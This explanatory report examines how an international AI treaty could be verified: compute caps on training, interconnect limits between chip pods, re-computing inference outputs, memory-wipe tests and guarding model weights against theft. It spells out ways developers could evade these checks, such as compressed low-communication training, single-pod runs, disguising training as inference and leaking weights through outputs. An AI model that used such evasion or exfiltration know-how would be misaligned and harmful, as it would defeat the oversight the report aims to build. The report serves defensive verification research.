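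| Project | Updating parameters (FLOP) | Generating text (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | MIRI draft's limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | 4.8 × 10²² | 6.4 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| New model trained partly on synthetic text | 8.4 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²³ | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

Both projects are legal if only the updates count toward the limit, and illegal if generation counts too. On a literal reading of the draft, the first is probably illegal and the second probably legal. The first developer could also generate all trillion tokens in advance and then fine-tune on the best quarter. This would take the same amount of computation, but only 4.8 × 10²² FLOP would clearly count. The resulting model would probably be worse, because it could not learn from its own attempts as they improved, but a limit shouldn't depend on the order in which a developer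 generates tokens and trains on them.

Inspectors would at least know about the synthetic text. Both projects are above the draft's monitoring threshold, so the developer would have to hand over all the training code and give inspectors access to all the data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could refuse a project they thought was exploiting the definition. A clear rule would be better than relying on their judgment, and the obvious one is to count all text generated for a run, including what the developer throws away. The rule would still have to cover text that is used for several models, or that a company first produced for its customers.

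Counting the computation used to generate text would do little to restrict learning from a strong teacher, however. Nvidia's small Olympiad model learned from hundreds of thousands of proofs and checks by a much larger model. A teacher using 50 billion parameters per token would need only 10²¹ FLOP to write 500,000 proofs of 20,000 tokens each, a thousandth of the limit for a new model. The proofs are valuable because of the computation that went into training the teacher, which may be far above the limit. If the rule also counted the teacher's training, it would forbid almost any use of text from today's leading models, and inspectors would have to work out where the text came from.

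### Models released before the agreement

Many strong models would already be in circulation when a treaty took effect, and further training can improve them considerably. For example, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, and gave it additional pretraining on code followed by reinforcement learning. This raised the model's score from 36% to 61% on Cursor's own coding test, and from 47% to 62% on a public test of command-line tasks. On a third test, Cursor's model scored 73.7%, hardly more than the 73.0% that Kimi's developer had reported for the original.

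The MIRI draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP would restrict such projects but still allow a fair amount of training. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token. If a developer generates four tokens for each one used in training, and all the generated tokens count toward the cap, the cap allows training on about 220 billion tokens. That is about six times the maximum estimated above for INTELLECT-2. Cursor's report does not give the total FLOP for Composer 2, so it is hard to tell whether the model would have been legal under the draft.

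European law is far more permissive about changes to existing models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1-405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over a hundred times the MIRI draft's cap.

The lower cap is also harder to enforce. At the speeds Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, a cluster of sixteen H100s would take one to four years to reach 10²³ FLOP, but ten such clusters together would take five weeks to five months. Reinforcement learning also loses less efficiency than other kinds of training when the clusters are far apart. It weakens the case for capping the links between chips too, since generating attempts needs so little communication.

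The draft's article on training also applies the cap to each run and has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so someone could improve a public model in many small stages without reporting any of them. A cap on all the post-training a model has received since the treaty began would close that gap in principle, but inspectors would need to know the history of every copy to apply it. Nobody tracks what people do with models they have downloaded.

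## Can limiting the links between chips block training and still allow inference?

Inspectors can't follow every downloaded model, but they could control how chips are connected at the data centers they know about. Thousands of chips training one model together have to exchange huge updates, while chips serving a finished model mostly take in text and send text back. An interconnect limit uses this difference by dividing a site's chips into pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything outside. Each pod can still answer users' questions, but training one model across many pods should become very slow. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five include such a limit.

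### From fixed sets to pods

The idea comes from work on American export controls. In the RAND working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) looked for technical safeguards that would let companies export AI chips otherwise covered by the controls. One was the "fixed set", a group of chips that can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. A foreign buyer could run models on a fixed set but could not easily combine hundreds of sets into a training cluster. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, another American proposal, also lists fixed sets among the ways to make exported chips less useful for prohibited work.

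*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how the chips could enforce the limit themselves. Each chip would connect only to the others in its set and would stop working if it detected altered firmware or an added chip. The paper also describes an adjustable cap. Chips would identify each other with cryptographic keys, and a regulator would decide how many an owner may connect and could raise that number for an approved training run.

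Both designs have unsolved problems. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and O'Gara and colleagues say it is still an open question how to securely add a replacement to a fixed set. They also warn that tampering with a few devices might defeat the limit, whereas getting around some other mechanisms would require compromising every chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart) proposes putting the limit in the networking equipment instead of the chips, so that it also works for chips already in use. A physical switch would set each pod's outside connection to either ordinary data-center speed (such as 400 Gbit/s) or about 1 Mbit/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 H100s, because Meta used about that many for each copy of Llama 3.1-405B during most of its training.

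Inspectors would visit at random and use cameras to watch the switches and cables between visits. They would also have to check the supply of networking equipment for modifications that make it run faster than it should. A metal enclosure around each pod could block radio signals. None of this requires access to a developer's code, data or model parameters, which is a big advantage when the states involved are rivals.

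### How much bandwidth does inference need?

Scher and Thiergart compare the traffic for training and inference with Llama 3.1-405B. A gradient for this model takes up about 810 GB, and a training step took about 6.2 seconds, so a pod that exchanged gradients at every step would have to send and receive 131 GB each second. The inference figure is for prompts because the model reads them about five times as fast as it writes answers. Meta reported that 16 H100s could read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, so a pod of 128 would read 40,000. At 17 bits per token, enough to identify one of the model's 128,000 possible tokens, that comes to 85 KB/s. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

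In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Joshua Clymer uses Google's total text traffic to estimate an average of 20 KB/s per rack of 100 H100s. Google was processing 480 trillion tokens of text a month and had the equivalent of about 3 million H100s, or 30,000 racks. That averages only about 6,000 tokens per second per rack, not the 12 billion stated in the post, but the 20 KB/s figure is still reasonable because a token takes up roughly two to four bytes. Racks that serve users full-time must carry more, because the average covers all of Google's chips, including any that were idle or training models.

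Newer chips also process text much faster. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) assumes up to 10,000 tokens per second on each chip for the model DeepSeek-R1. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing's design for a similar system, considers a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running at full speed, with a generous allowance for encryption and other overhead. It also considers prompts that contain many images.

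| Estimate | Hardware and use | Traffic | In Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | Average Google rack, about 100 H100-equivalents | 20 KB/s | 0.16 |
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s reading text | 85 KB/s | 0.7 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 72 newer chips | 1.4 MB/s | 11 |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s reading text | 5–6 MB/s | 40–48 |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s reading many images | 30–60 MB/s | 240–480 |

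A limit of 1 Mbit/s is enough for the first two cases but less than a tenth of what the third needs. Scher and Thiergart offer it only as an illustration and expect any limit to change over time. A treaty would probably have to set different limits for different chips and uses, and raise them as chips became faster. Compressing the text would help, but images would still need far more than the limit allows.

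### A test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the mechanism on two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. The machines exchanged 2 to 3 GB/s while training a model together. When they answered text questions, traffic averaged around 10 KB/s, at least 200,000 times less. Generating images raised it to as much as 700 KB/s. Generating video used less than that because the chips took so long to compute each clip.

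They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo. With an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Their monitor, which was set to raise an alarm at 1 MB/s, still detected the run easily because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s.

The result confirms that ordinary training and inference look very different on the network. It is weaker evidence about what a determined cheat could do, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. They tested only a basic version of DiLoCo and did not try strong compression. An update for an eight-billion-parameter model is 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and would take 4.4 hours to send at 1 MB/s. Compressed a hundredfold, it would take less than three minutes.

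The image result also offers limited reassurance because it comes from a small cluster. It stayed below 1 MB/s on a cluster of four chips handling one request every two seconds, but a pod of 128 chips producing images at the same rate per chip could need about 22 MB/s at peak times.

### How much would the limits slow a training run?

Scher and Thiergart want a limit that makes a large training run take about a hundred times as long. The next table applies four proposed limits to the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, whose full update is 1.6 × 10¹² bits. The last column assumes that the developer compresses updates a hundredfold and that each pod computes for 5,000 seconds (500 steps of ten seconds), then stops computing while it sends its update.

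| Limit per pod | Suggested by | Time to send a full update | Time to send a compressed update | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s (0.8 Mbit/s) | Clymer | 23 days | 5.6 hours | 5 times |
| 1 Mbit/s | Scher and Thiergart | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours | 4.2 times |
| 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s) | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2.3 days | 33 minutes | 1.4 times |
| 1 Gbit/s | Lucid Computing | 27 minutes | 16 seconds | Almost none |

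Without low-communication methods, even the loosest of these limits would slow training severely, because the pods would have to send a full update after every ten seconds of work. With those methods, none of the limits would slow training by anywhere near a hundredfold. If the pods had to send and receive one after the other, the slowdown at 1 Mbit/s would rise to about sevenfold.

Scher and Thiergart allowed for low-communication training and hundredfold compression, and still found that 1 Mbit/s would slow a run about a hundredfold. Their result differs from the example's because their pods process less text between exchanges. In their calculation, a pod takes 100 steps of about 130,000 tokens each. In the example, it takes 500 steps of about 840,000 tokens each, and 128 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed can process one step in ten seconds. Scher and Thiergart based their numbers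 on research available in 2024, and called their adjustment for low-communication training rough and a large source of error.

Slowing training in the example a hundredfold would take a limit of about 32 kbit/s, or 4 KB/s. That is a fifth of Clymer's average for a Google rack, so the limit would also block a lot of ordinary inference. The large gap between training and inference therefore disappears, at least for a model that fits in one pod.

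A slowdown of four to seven times still matters. Suppose a declared site has a hundred pods, or 12,800 H100s. With fast links, it could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. At 1 Mbit/s per pod, it could perform between 2 and 4 × 10²⁵. Averaging a hundred copies of the model would reduce the effective compute by another factor of three, going by the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to much smaller runs, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of conventional training. The limit would reduce the training the site could do in a year by more than a factor of ten, but the site could still reach the EU's threshold and far exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP above which the MIRI draft bans training.

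These figures depend on low-communication methods still working over links about a hundred times slower than those used to train Covenant-72B. Whether the methods work depends only on how rarely the pods exchange updates and how far they can compress them, not on the link speed itself. Researchers have tested the update frequency and compression assumed here.

Clymer is also pessimistic, concluding that restricting communication alone might hardly slow training, and proposes adding strict checks on what the chips store and compute. Reinforcement learning needs even less communication between pods, so the limit constrains it even less.

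### Models too large for one pod

The limits are much more effective against very large models. At the 12 bytes per parameter given earlier, the 10,240 GB of memory in 128 H100s can hold the data structures needed to train a model with about 850 billion parameters. Developers can raise that figure by storing some numbers with fewer bits. To train a model too large for one pod, they have to split each copy across several pods, which must then exchange activations for every token.

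Scher and Thiergart consider a model divided among 128 pods. Even with a design that has unusually little traffic between layers, 1 Mbit/s allows only 12.5 tokens per second. Hundredfold compression would raise that to 1,250. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B used the same number of chips and processed 2.6 million tokens per second, about two thousand times the rate with compression.

Lucid Computing's design relies on this advantage, so its limit can be a thousand times looser than Scher and Thiergart's. The company sizes each pod to serve the largest model in current use, which it guesses has six trillion parameters. Someone trying to train a model ten times that size would have to split it among at least 16 pods. A router would also send each request to a random pod, so one pod could not reliably pass its results to another.

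Lucid Computing estimates that these measures would make training the larger model at least 350 times less efficient. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP that would otherwise occupy about 440 racks for three months would take 10,000 racks about four years. But the penalty could fall to about 25 times if the random routing failed and the traffic compressed well. An AI research tool produced the calculations, and nobody has yet built the system or tried to defeat it.

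The company says its estimates do not cover models that fit inside a pod. It expects the router and the limit together to keep such models from using several pods efficiently, but the limit alone would not, because the compressed update in the example takes only 16 seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s.

### What one pod can train by itself

Limiting a pod's outside links doesn't affect training done entirely inside the pod. The table shows how long one pod would need to reach various thresholds. The H100s run at 40% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and the last column uses Lucid Computing's estimate of 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for a rack.

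| Training computation (FLOP) | Rule at this level | 128 H100s | 72 GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | MIRI draft's ban on post-training | 23 days | 4 days |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft's ban on training | 230 days | 40 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold | 6.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²⁶ | Californian threshold | 63 years | 11 years |

Lucid Computing's figure for the rack's speed looks too high. Rahman's figures for Nvidia's closely related B200 chips imply that 72 of them are about as fast as 162 H100s. At that speed, they would need 180 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or 90 days with 8-bit arithmetic. A slower rack would also roughly halve the 350-fold penalty, because the rack could do less training even without limits on its links.

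Either way, a single pod could break the MIRI draft's ban in well under a year, without sending anything to another pod. A site with 100,000 H100s would have about 780 such pods, and each could train a different model. Clymer points out that developers could also learn a lot from many small experiments running side by side, since only the results would have to leave each pod.

Smaller pods would help with this but would interfere with inference. For a 10²⁴ FLOP training run to take at least two years, a pod could have no more than about 40 H100s. But even at 8 bits per parameter, a model with six trillion parameters takes up 6,000 GB, the memory of 75 H100s. A pod that can serve the largest existing models is therefore big enough to train a forbidden one. This is much less of a problem for a cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, which a single pod of H100s could not reach in a lifetime of continuous use. Interconnect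 limits therefore suit a treaty that bans only the largest runs. A treaty with a threshold as low as the MIRI draft's would also need some way to check what each pod is computing.

### What would honest users lose?

The most immediate problem is loading a model onto the chips, which would take 75 days for Llama 3.1-405B at 1 Mbit/s. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow fast transfers at set times, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the model to a server that inspectors trust, which would check it before passing it to the pod.

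Scher and Thiergart also expect that some pods might have to stop producing images and video. Others could keep doing so under closer supervision. They think the limits would hinder text generation only slightly if regulators set them with good information about what developers need.

Lucid Computing's version would require more of developers. AI agents often search the web or run programs as they work, but Lucid's pods could do neither. A pod would have to send a request to outside software, which would carry out the task and return the result as a new message. Because that message could arrive at a different pod, it would have to include the whole conversation so far. The company thinks developers could adapt with modest changes to their systems. It expects much more disruption for researchers who debug software directly on the chips, install their own programs or fine-tune models.

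Some lawful uses need fast links between pods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test scientific programs such as weather simulations, or the many experiments AI developers run between major training runs. Under the MIRI draft, developers could also get approval for some training below the banned level. An operator could turn the switches back to full speed for approved work, which makes the system flexible but also easy to abandon. Scher and Thiergart compare this to the United States' withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran. A government that left the treaty could make its data centers ready for training again almost immediately.

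### How close is it to being ready?

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated interconnect limits as highly feasible and expected them to take less than two years to develop. They thought the physical inspections would be straightforward and that keeping pods from communicating in other ways would be harder but possible. Two years later, the public work consists of prototypes and designs.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin think an engineering team could install monitoring software like theirs in a couple of person-weeks. A company could use it now to build some confidence in its claims, but a treaty could not rely on it, because the developer under inspection would control both the software and the machines it runs on. The counters built into H100s, which record traffic on the chip's links, have a similar weakness. Ansari notes that their designers meant them for debugging, not for resisting tampering.

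Separate hardware would be harder to manipulate. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, built a prototype in 2026 that uses dedicated network processors to limit the bandwidth of each tray of chips. Lucid Computing plans to build its own system and let others attack it. Clymer thinks that with a year's notice, governments could securely install limiters that cap bandwidth at 100 KB/s.

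Computer security research also offers a relevant design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes how to protect models from theft by foreign governments by dividing a site into isolated parts connected by devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND says operators could build such sites today with proven technology. But it recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them impractical for most other uses.

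## Can the computation used for inference be monitored?

An interconnect limit doesn't show what a pod of chips is computing. Any limit on training requires inspectors to confirm that chips declared for inference are not training a model. Inspectors may also want to limit or inspect inference itself, for example to stop people from using a model to design weapons. Ruling out hidden training is easier, because inspectors only have to establish that the chips are busy with the declared work, not judge whether that work is harmful.

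In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer estimates how good the checks for hidden training need to be. He would be confident that they slowed training substantially, given today's algorithms, if inspectors could do at least one of three things:

- account for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory
- wipe the chips' memory every few minutes
- re-compute outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the data leaving the site is unexplained

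These thresholds are rough, since he spent about a week on the question, but they give the experiments a useful standard to meet.

### How a check would work

Several research groups have proposed much the same procedure:

1. The developer declares which model it is running, and on what chips and software. It also keeps a record of every request and answer.
2. Network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing through a cable, record a short fingerprint (a hash) of everything that enters or leaves the site. Changing one character of the data would change the hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash.
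3. Inspectors later pick some of the hashes at random.
4. The developer sends the matching requests and answers to a facility that both sides trust. The facility checks them against the hashes and runs the requests again on the declared model.
5. The facility tells the inspectors only whether the answers match.
6. The inspectors estimate how much chip time the declared work needed, and compare that with the time the chips had.

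The developer will worry that the taps leak secrets, and the inspectors will worry that the developer has tampered with them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's components. The inspectors' component computes the hashes. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything that component sends, so the developer can confirm that it sends only hashes. Another component standardizes the timing and labeling of outgoing data so that neither can carry hidden messages.

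They think the design would work for sites with more than 100,000 chips, and that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has yet tested the whole system. The design relies on guards and inspections to ensure that the site has no other way to communicate.

Taps at the edge of a site can help keep the results of undeclared work from leaving, but they do not show what happens inside. Baker and colleagues suggest adding taps between servers, or even between individual chips, to record a random sample of the internal traffic. They list, as one of several open problems, how to tell from such a sample that a cluster did only the declared work.

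### Answers that change from run to run

Re-running a request does not always produce the same answer. Language models choose each token partly at random, but the developer can easily repeat those choices by recording the seed, the number from which the software generates them. Differences in rounding are harder to deal with. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is handling at once. Occasionally the difference is enough to change a token, and then the rest of the answer changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice turned off, and gave 80 distinct answers.

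Their own method tolerates these differences. The inspector's computer reads the recorded answer and works out which token the declared model would have chosen at each position with the same seed. This is three to five times faster than generating the answer again, and over 98% of tokens match. When a token doesn't match, the method scores how far it was from being the model's choice, and the inspector averages the scores over many tokens.

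Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this would expose a provider that did not run the model it advertised. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they could almost always detect a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter, in the best case after 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the inspector and the provider used different chips, the method could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes in a model with 30 billion parameters. Using the same chips and software on both sides solved this problem.

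Treaty verifiers instead need to know how much undeclared information could leave the site inside answers that pass the check. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) calculates an upper bound on this amount, with the aim of stopping thieves from smuggling out a model's parameters (its weights). For a model with 30 billion parameters, the bound is below 0.5% of the information the answers could theoretically carry. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while the introduction gives 0.01%. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one day.

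That is still fifty times Clymer's limit of 0.01%. At his limit, the same theft would take about 27 years.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove the differences altogether. He found that standard software on Nvidia chips gives exactly the same result every time if five things stay the same: the type of chip, the model's parameters, the way the chips divide up the model, the software, and the number of requests in each batch. A few routines for compressed models were exceptions because they add numbers in whatever order the numbers arrive. He also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate results exactly.

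If this holds up, each check gives a pass or fail, and the third of Clymer's conditions looks achievable. The rounding errors also depend on batch size, so they can reveal that a chip was processing more requests than the developer declared.

The program, however, imitates a model with only four billion parameters, and it does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use (in which each token passes through only part of the model). Cankaya got identical results when he re-ran several such models on real chips, but in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs on a graphics chip produced different tokens. Some developers use software whose results don't depend on the batch size. That makes answers easier to reproduce but removes the evidence of extra requests, so a treaty might have to specify which software is allowed.

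### How many answers do inspectors have to check?

Suppose a share p of the recorded answers is false, meaning the declared model did not produce them. If every check of a false answer exposes it, the chance that k random checks find at least one is P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula used earlier for repeated attempts. The table shows this chance for three values of p.

| Share of answers that are false | Chance of catching one with 3,200 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
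|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 29,956 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of answers, so a service with a billion users needs no more checks than one with a million. The chance of detection also grows as inspectors continue checking. If they make 3,200 checks every day, a developer who falsifies 0.01% of its answers has a 27% chance of being caught on the first day and a 96% chance of being caught within ten days.

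The checks also take little computation. In Cankaya's example, a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, and each request and its answer total 6,000 tokens. Re-running 3,200 of these pairs takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do in under three hours. Generating the answers token by token, as an exact check requires, would take several times as long.

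The formula assumes that the checks are independent, but the 3,200 answers in the example may not be, because they come from only 50 batches of 64. If the false answers were concentrated in 0.1% of the batches, 50 batches would have only a 5% chance of including one. Inspectors should therefore take each answer from a different batch. This could take up to 64 times as much computation, because the facility has to run batches of the same size, but one chip could still do it in about a week.

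False alarms are a bigger problem than the cost of checking. If 0.1% of the answers are false, 3,200 checks would cover only about three real violations, while a false-alarm rate of 1% per check would produce about 32 false alarms. Inspectors would have to investigate every alarm or raise the threshold for an alarm and miss some violations. The best reason to want exact checks is that they would avoid this choice.

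### Does the declared work explain all the chip time?

Matching answers prove that the declared work took place, but the chips could have done other work as well. Inspectors therefore also need compute accounting, and for inference they can't just add up FLOP. In the earlier example of a small model served to millions of people, each H100 ran at only about 3% of its rated speed, so a count of FLOP would leave about 97% of the chip's capacity unexplained even if the developer was honest.

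Clymer proposes measuring time or memory instead. The trusted facility re-runs a sample of requests, measures the chip-hours or memory they use, and scales the result up to the whole site. For example, a site with 10,000 H100s has 240,000 chip-hours available a day. If inspectors estimate from the sample that the declared requests needed 228,000, they have accounted for 95% of the available chip-hours.

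The rest equals 500 chips running all day, which could reach the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban in about two months. Clymer chose 95% because he thinks a state might be able to hide about 5% of its chips anyway, so more precise accounting at declared sites would add little. His choice makes sense if the aim is to slow training at the frontier. A cap as low as the MIRI draft's would need much more precise accounting.

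The estimate must also reflect how long the work needed to take, which may be less than the time it took. Baker and colleagues list three signs of undeclared work that sensors outside the chips could help reveal: declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, chips that draw more power than the work requires, and an unexpected pattern in physical measurements such as power or temperature. Recognizing any of these signs requires knowing how efficiently the declared work could run, and estimating this is another open problem they list.

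Power readings alone are weak evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone who accepted a modest loss of speed could probably make training resemble inference. Scher and Thiergart recommend giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they can measure the power use of chips known to be running the approved model. Inspectors could then rely on power readings alone, comparing them with this baseline. Developers often change the model or the software, and inspectors would presumably have to measure the baseline again each time.

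### Testing and wiping memory

The counters in current chips are not built to resist tampering, although reading them would be a simpler way to find out what the chips had been doing. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for tests that would work even if the inspectors trusted neither the chip nor the computer it sits in.

One test sends a chip puzzles and times the answers. On a T4, an older Nvidia chip, the puzzles took longer when a language model was also running, and a model with 7 billion parameters caused more delay than one with about 1 billion. Another test fills part of the chip's memory with random data and then, at unpredictable moments, requests a result that depends on that data. A chip that still holds the data can answer faster than one that has to fetch it from elsewhere. The memory test uses little power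 because it runs only occasionally, whereas constant puzzles use a lot. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as statistical indicators, not proof.

Clymer would use a similar test to confirm that a chip's memory had been wiped. Inspectors would have the chips fill nearly all their memory with data that anyone can regenerate from a seed. They would then request pieces of it from randomly chosen chips. If a chip returns the right pieces faster than it could regenerate them, the data must be in its memory, which leaves little room for anything else. The developer would then reload the approved model over a fast connection reserved for that purpose.

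The test has to be extremely thorough because a one-gigabyte model would take up only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each. Clymer initially thought memory wipes might be impractical, partly because the chips' built-in software may use memory that inspectors cannot see.

Wipes every few minutes would be enough because a bandwidth limit makes it slow to put anything back. At 100 KB/s, loading a three-gigabyte model takes more than eight hours. The wipes would also slow down honest developers' work. Reloading Llama 3.1-405B over a 400 Gbit/s connection takes about 16 seconds. Doing this every five minutes would take up at least 5% of the chips' time, plus the time for the test itself, and the chips would have to start processing any unfinished conversations again.

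### How soon could this be ready?

Clymer first called it an open question whether any of the three measures could be ready at short notice, but after more thought and discussion he added a note that developing them quickly was feasible. He was most hopeful about re-computing outputs and checks that account for the chips' memory. Cankaya's results support his view on re-computing outputs. There is much less evidence for the memory checks, because Monfared and colleagues worked with individual chips and not whole racks.

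Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about timing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judge that states cannot verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. States would need to build special monitoring hardware, install it in data centers, and set up a data center that both sides have verified. This task is harder than Clymer's, because Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, and that inspectors have to check military and intelligence systems without learning their secrets. Clymer mainly wants to slow training by a year or so, during which governments could develop something better.

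### Protecting the developer's secrets

A government is unlikely to hand its best model to a rival's inspectors, and users won't want strangers to read their conversations. The developer has to be satisfied that the trusted facility won't leak either, and the inspectors have to be satisfied that its results are real. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides divide control of the facility, which does not exist yet. The inspectors would supply and operate the chips, so they would know that nobody had rigged the test. The developer's side would guard the building, block radio signals and search people as they left, so it would know that only the agreed results came out.

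Chips with built-in protection for secret data could make this easier, but the protection is not reliable enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the technology that it and AMD use for this protection.

In principle, a developer could avoid sharing the model by using cryptography to prove that a particular model gave a particular answer. Inspectors can check such a proof without seeing the model's parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* reports a proof of this kind for Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. Checking it took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, but the developer's side of a single run took 13.9 hours. At that speed, one machine would need about five years to prove 3,200 answers. The proof also covered only 5 of the 163 pieces into which the researchers had divided the computation, so a single false piece would go unnoticed 97% of the time. The method might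 suit a few very sensitive checks, but not routine inspection.

### Inspecting inference itself

The checks described so far are meant to show that the chips are not being used for training. If a treaty also restricted how much inference a country could do, inspectors could use the same records to add it up. The outgoing text alone would not be enough, because a reasoning model may write 100,000 tokens internally and send the user only a few sentences, but inspectors could re-run a sample of requests to measure how long the reasoning was. A service that used 100,000 chips to give a small model the abilities of a larger one would be hard to disguise.

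Rules about what people use a model for are harder to enforce. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors must know about every running copy of the model, and the required oversight must apply to each one. The oversight could be a filter, a small program that checks requests and answers for signs of weapons work, for example. They think such filters could be ready within one or two years.

Random checks can't replace the filter, because they are bad at finding rare events, even though they are good at catching widespread cheating. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of including a dangerous one. The filter therefore has to examine every conversation. Inspectors can then check a random sample to confirm that the filter was running and gave the results the developer reported. The inspectors would still depend on the filter being good, because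 re-running it would repeat its mistakes.

### Copies outside the monitored sites

All these checks take place at sites that inspectors know about, and most of the proposals, including the one by Baker and colleagues, are meant for large sites. The checks would cover a commercial service, and probably a large program of automated AI research, but not someone who runs a copied model on a few chips to get a few answers. The hardest condition to meet is that inspectors know about every copy of a model.

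For models that are still secret, the most promising approach is to keep the parameters from spreading. MIRI thinks that monitoring every copy may be possible if developers can secure a model in a small number of data centers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the necessary security would take one to five years to develop. It would have to be stricter than ordinary protection against theft, because the government that runs the data center might want an unmonitored copy. Checking the model's outputs would make it very slow to smuggle the parameters out through them. However, Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody can carry off a storage device or use another hidden channel, so much of the protection would still have to come from guards and physical barriers.

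Developers could also encrypt the parameters so that only approved chips can read them, which would make a stolen copy useless on other hardware. This works only if nobody can extract the keys from the approved chips. A more speculative idea is to run one part of the model, such as a single layer, only at a monitored site, so that a copy of the rest would not work on its own. This fails if someone can recreate the missing part.

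None of this helps with models that anyone can already download, some of which run on clusters too small to need registering. Governments could instead try to restrict the chips so that they cannot run models without approval. Scher and Thiergart think that such restrictions would take two to six years to develop and would have to cover nearly all AI chips. They think the restrictions are probably infeasible for models that run on consumer hardware, but might still help if those models ran much more slowly on that hardware.
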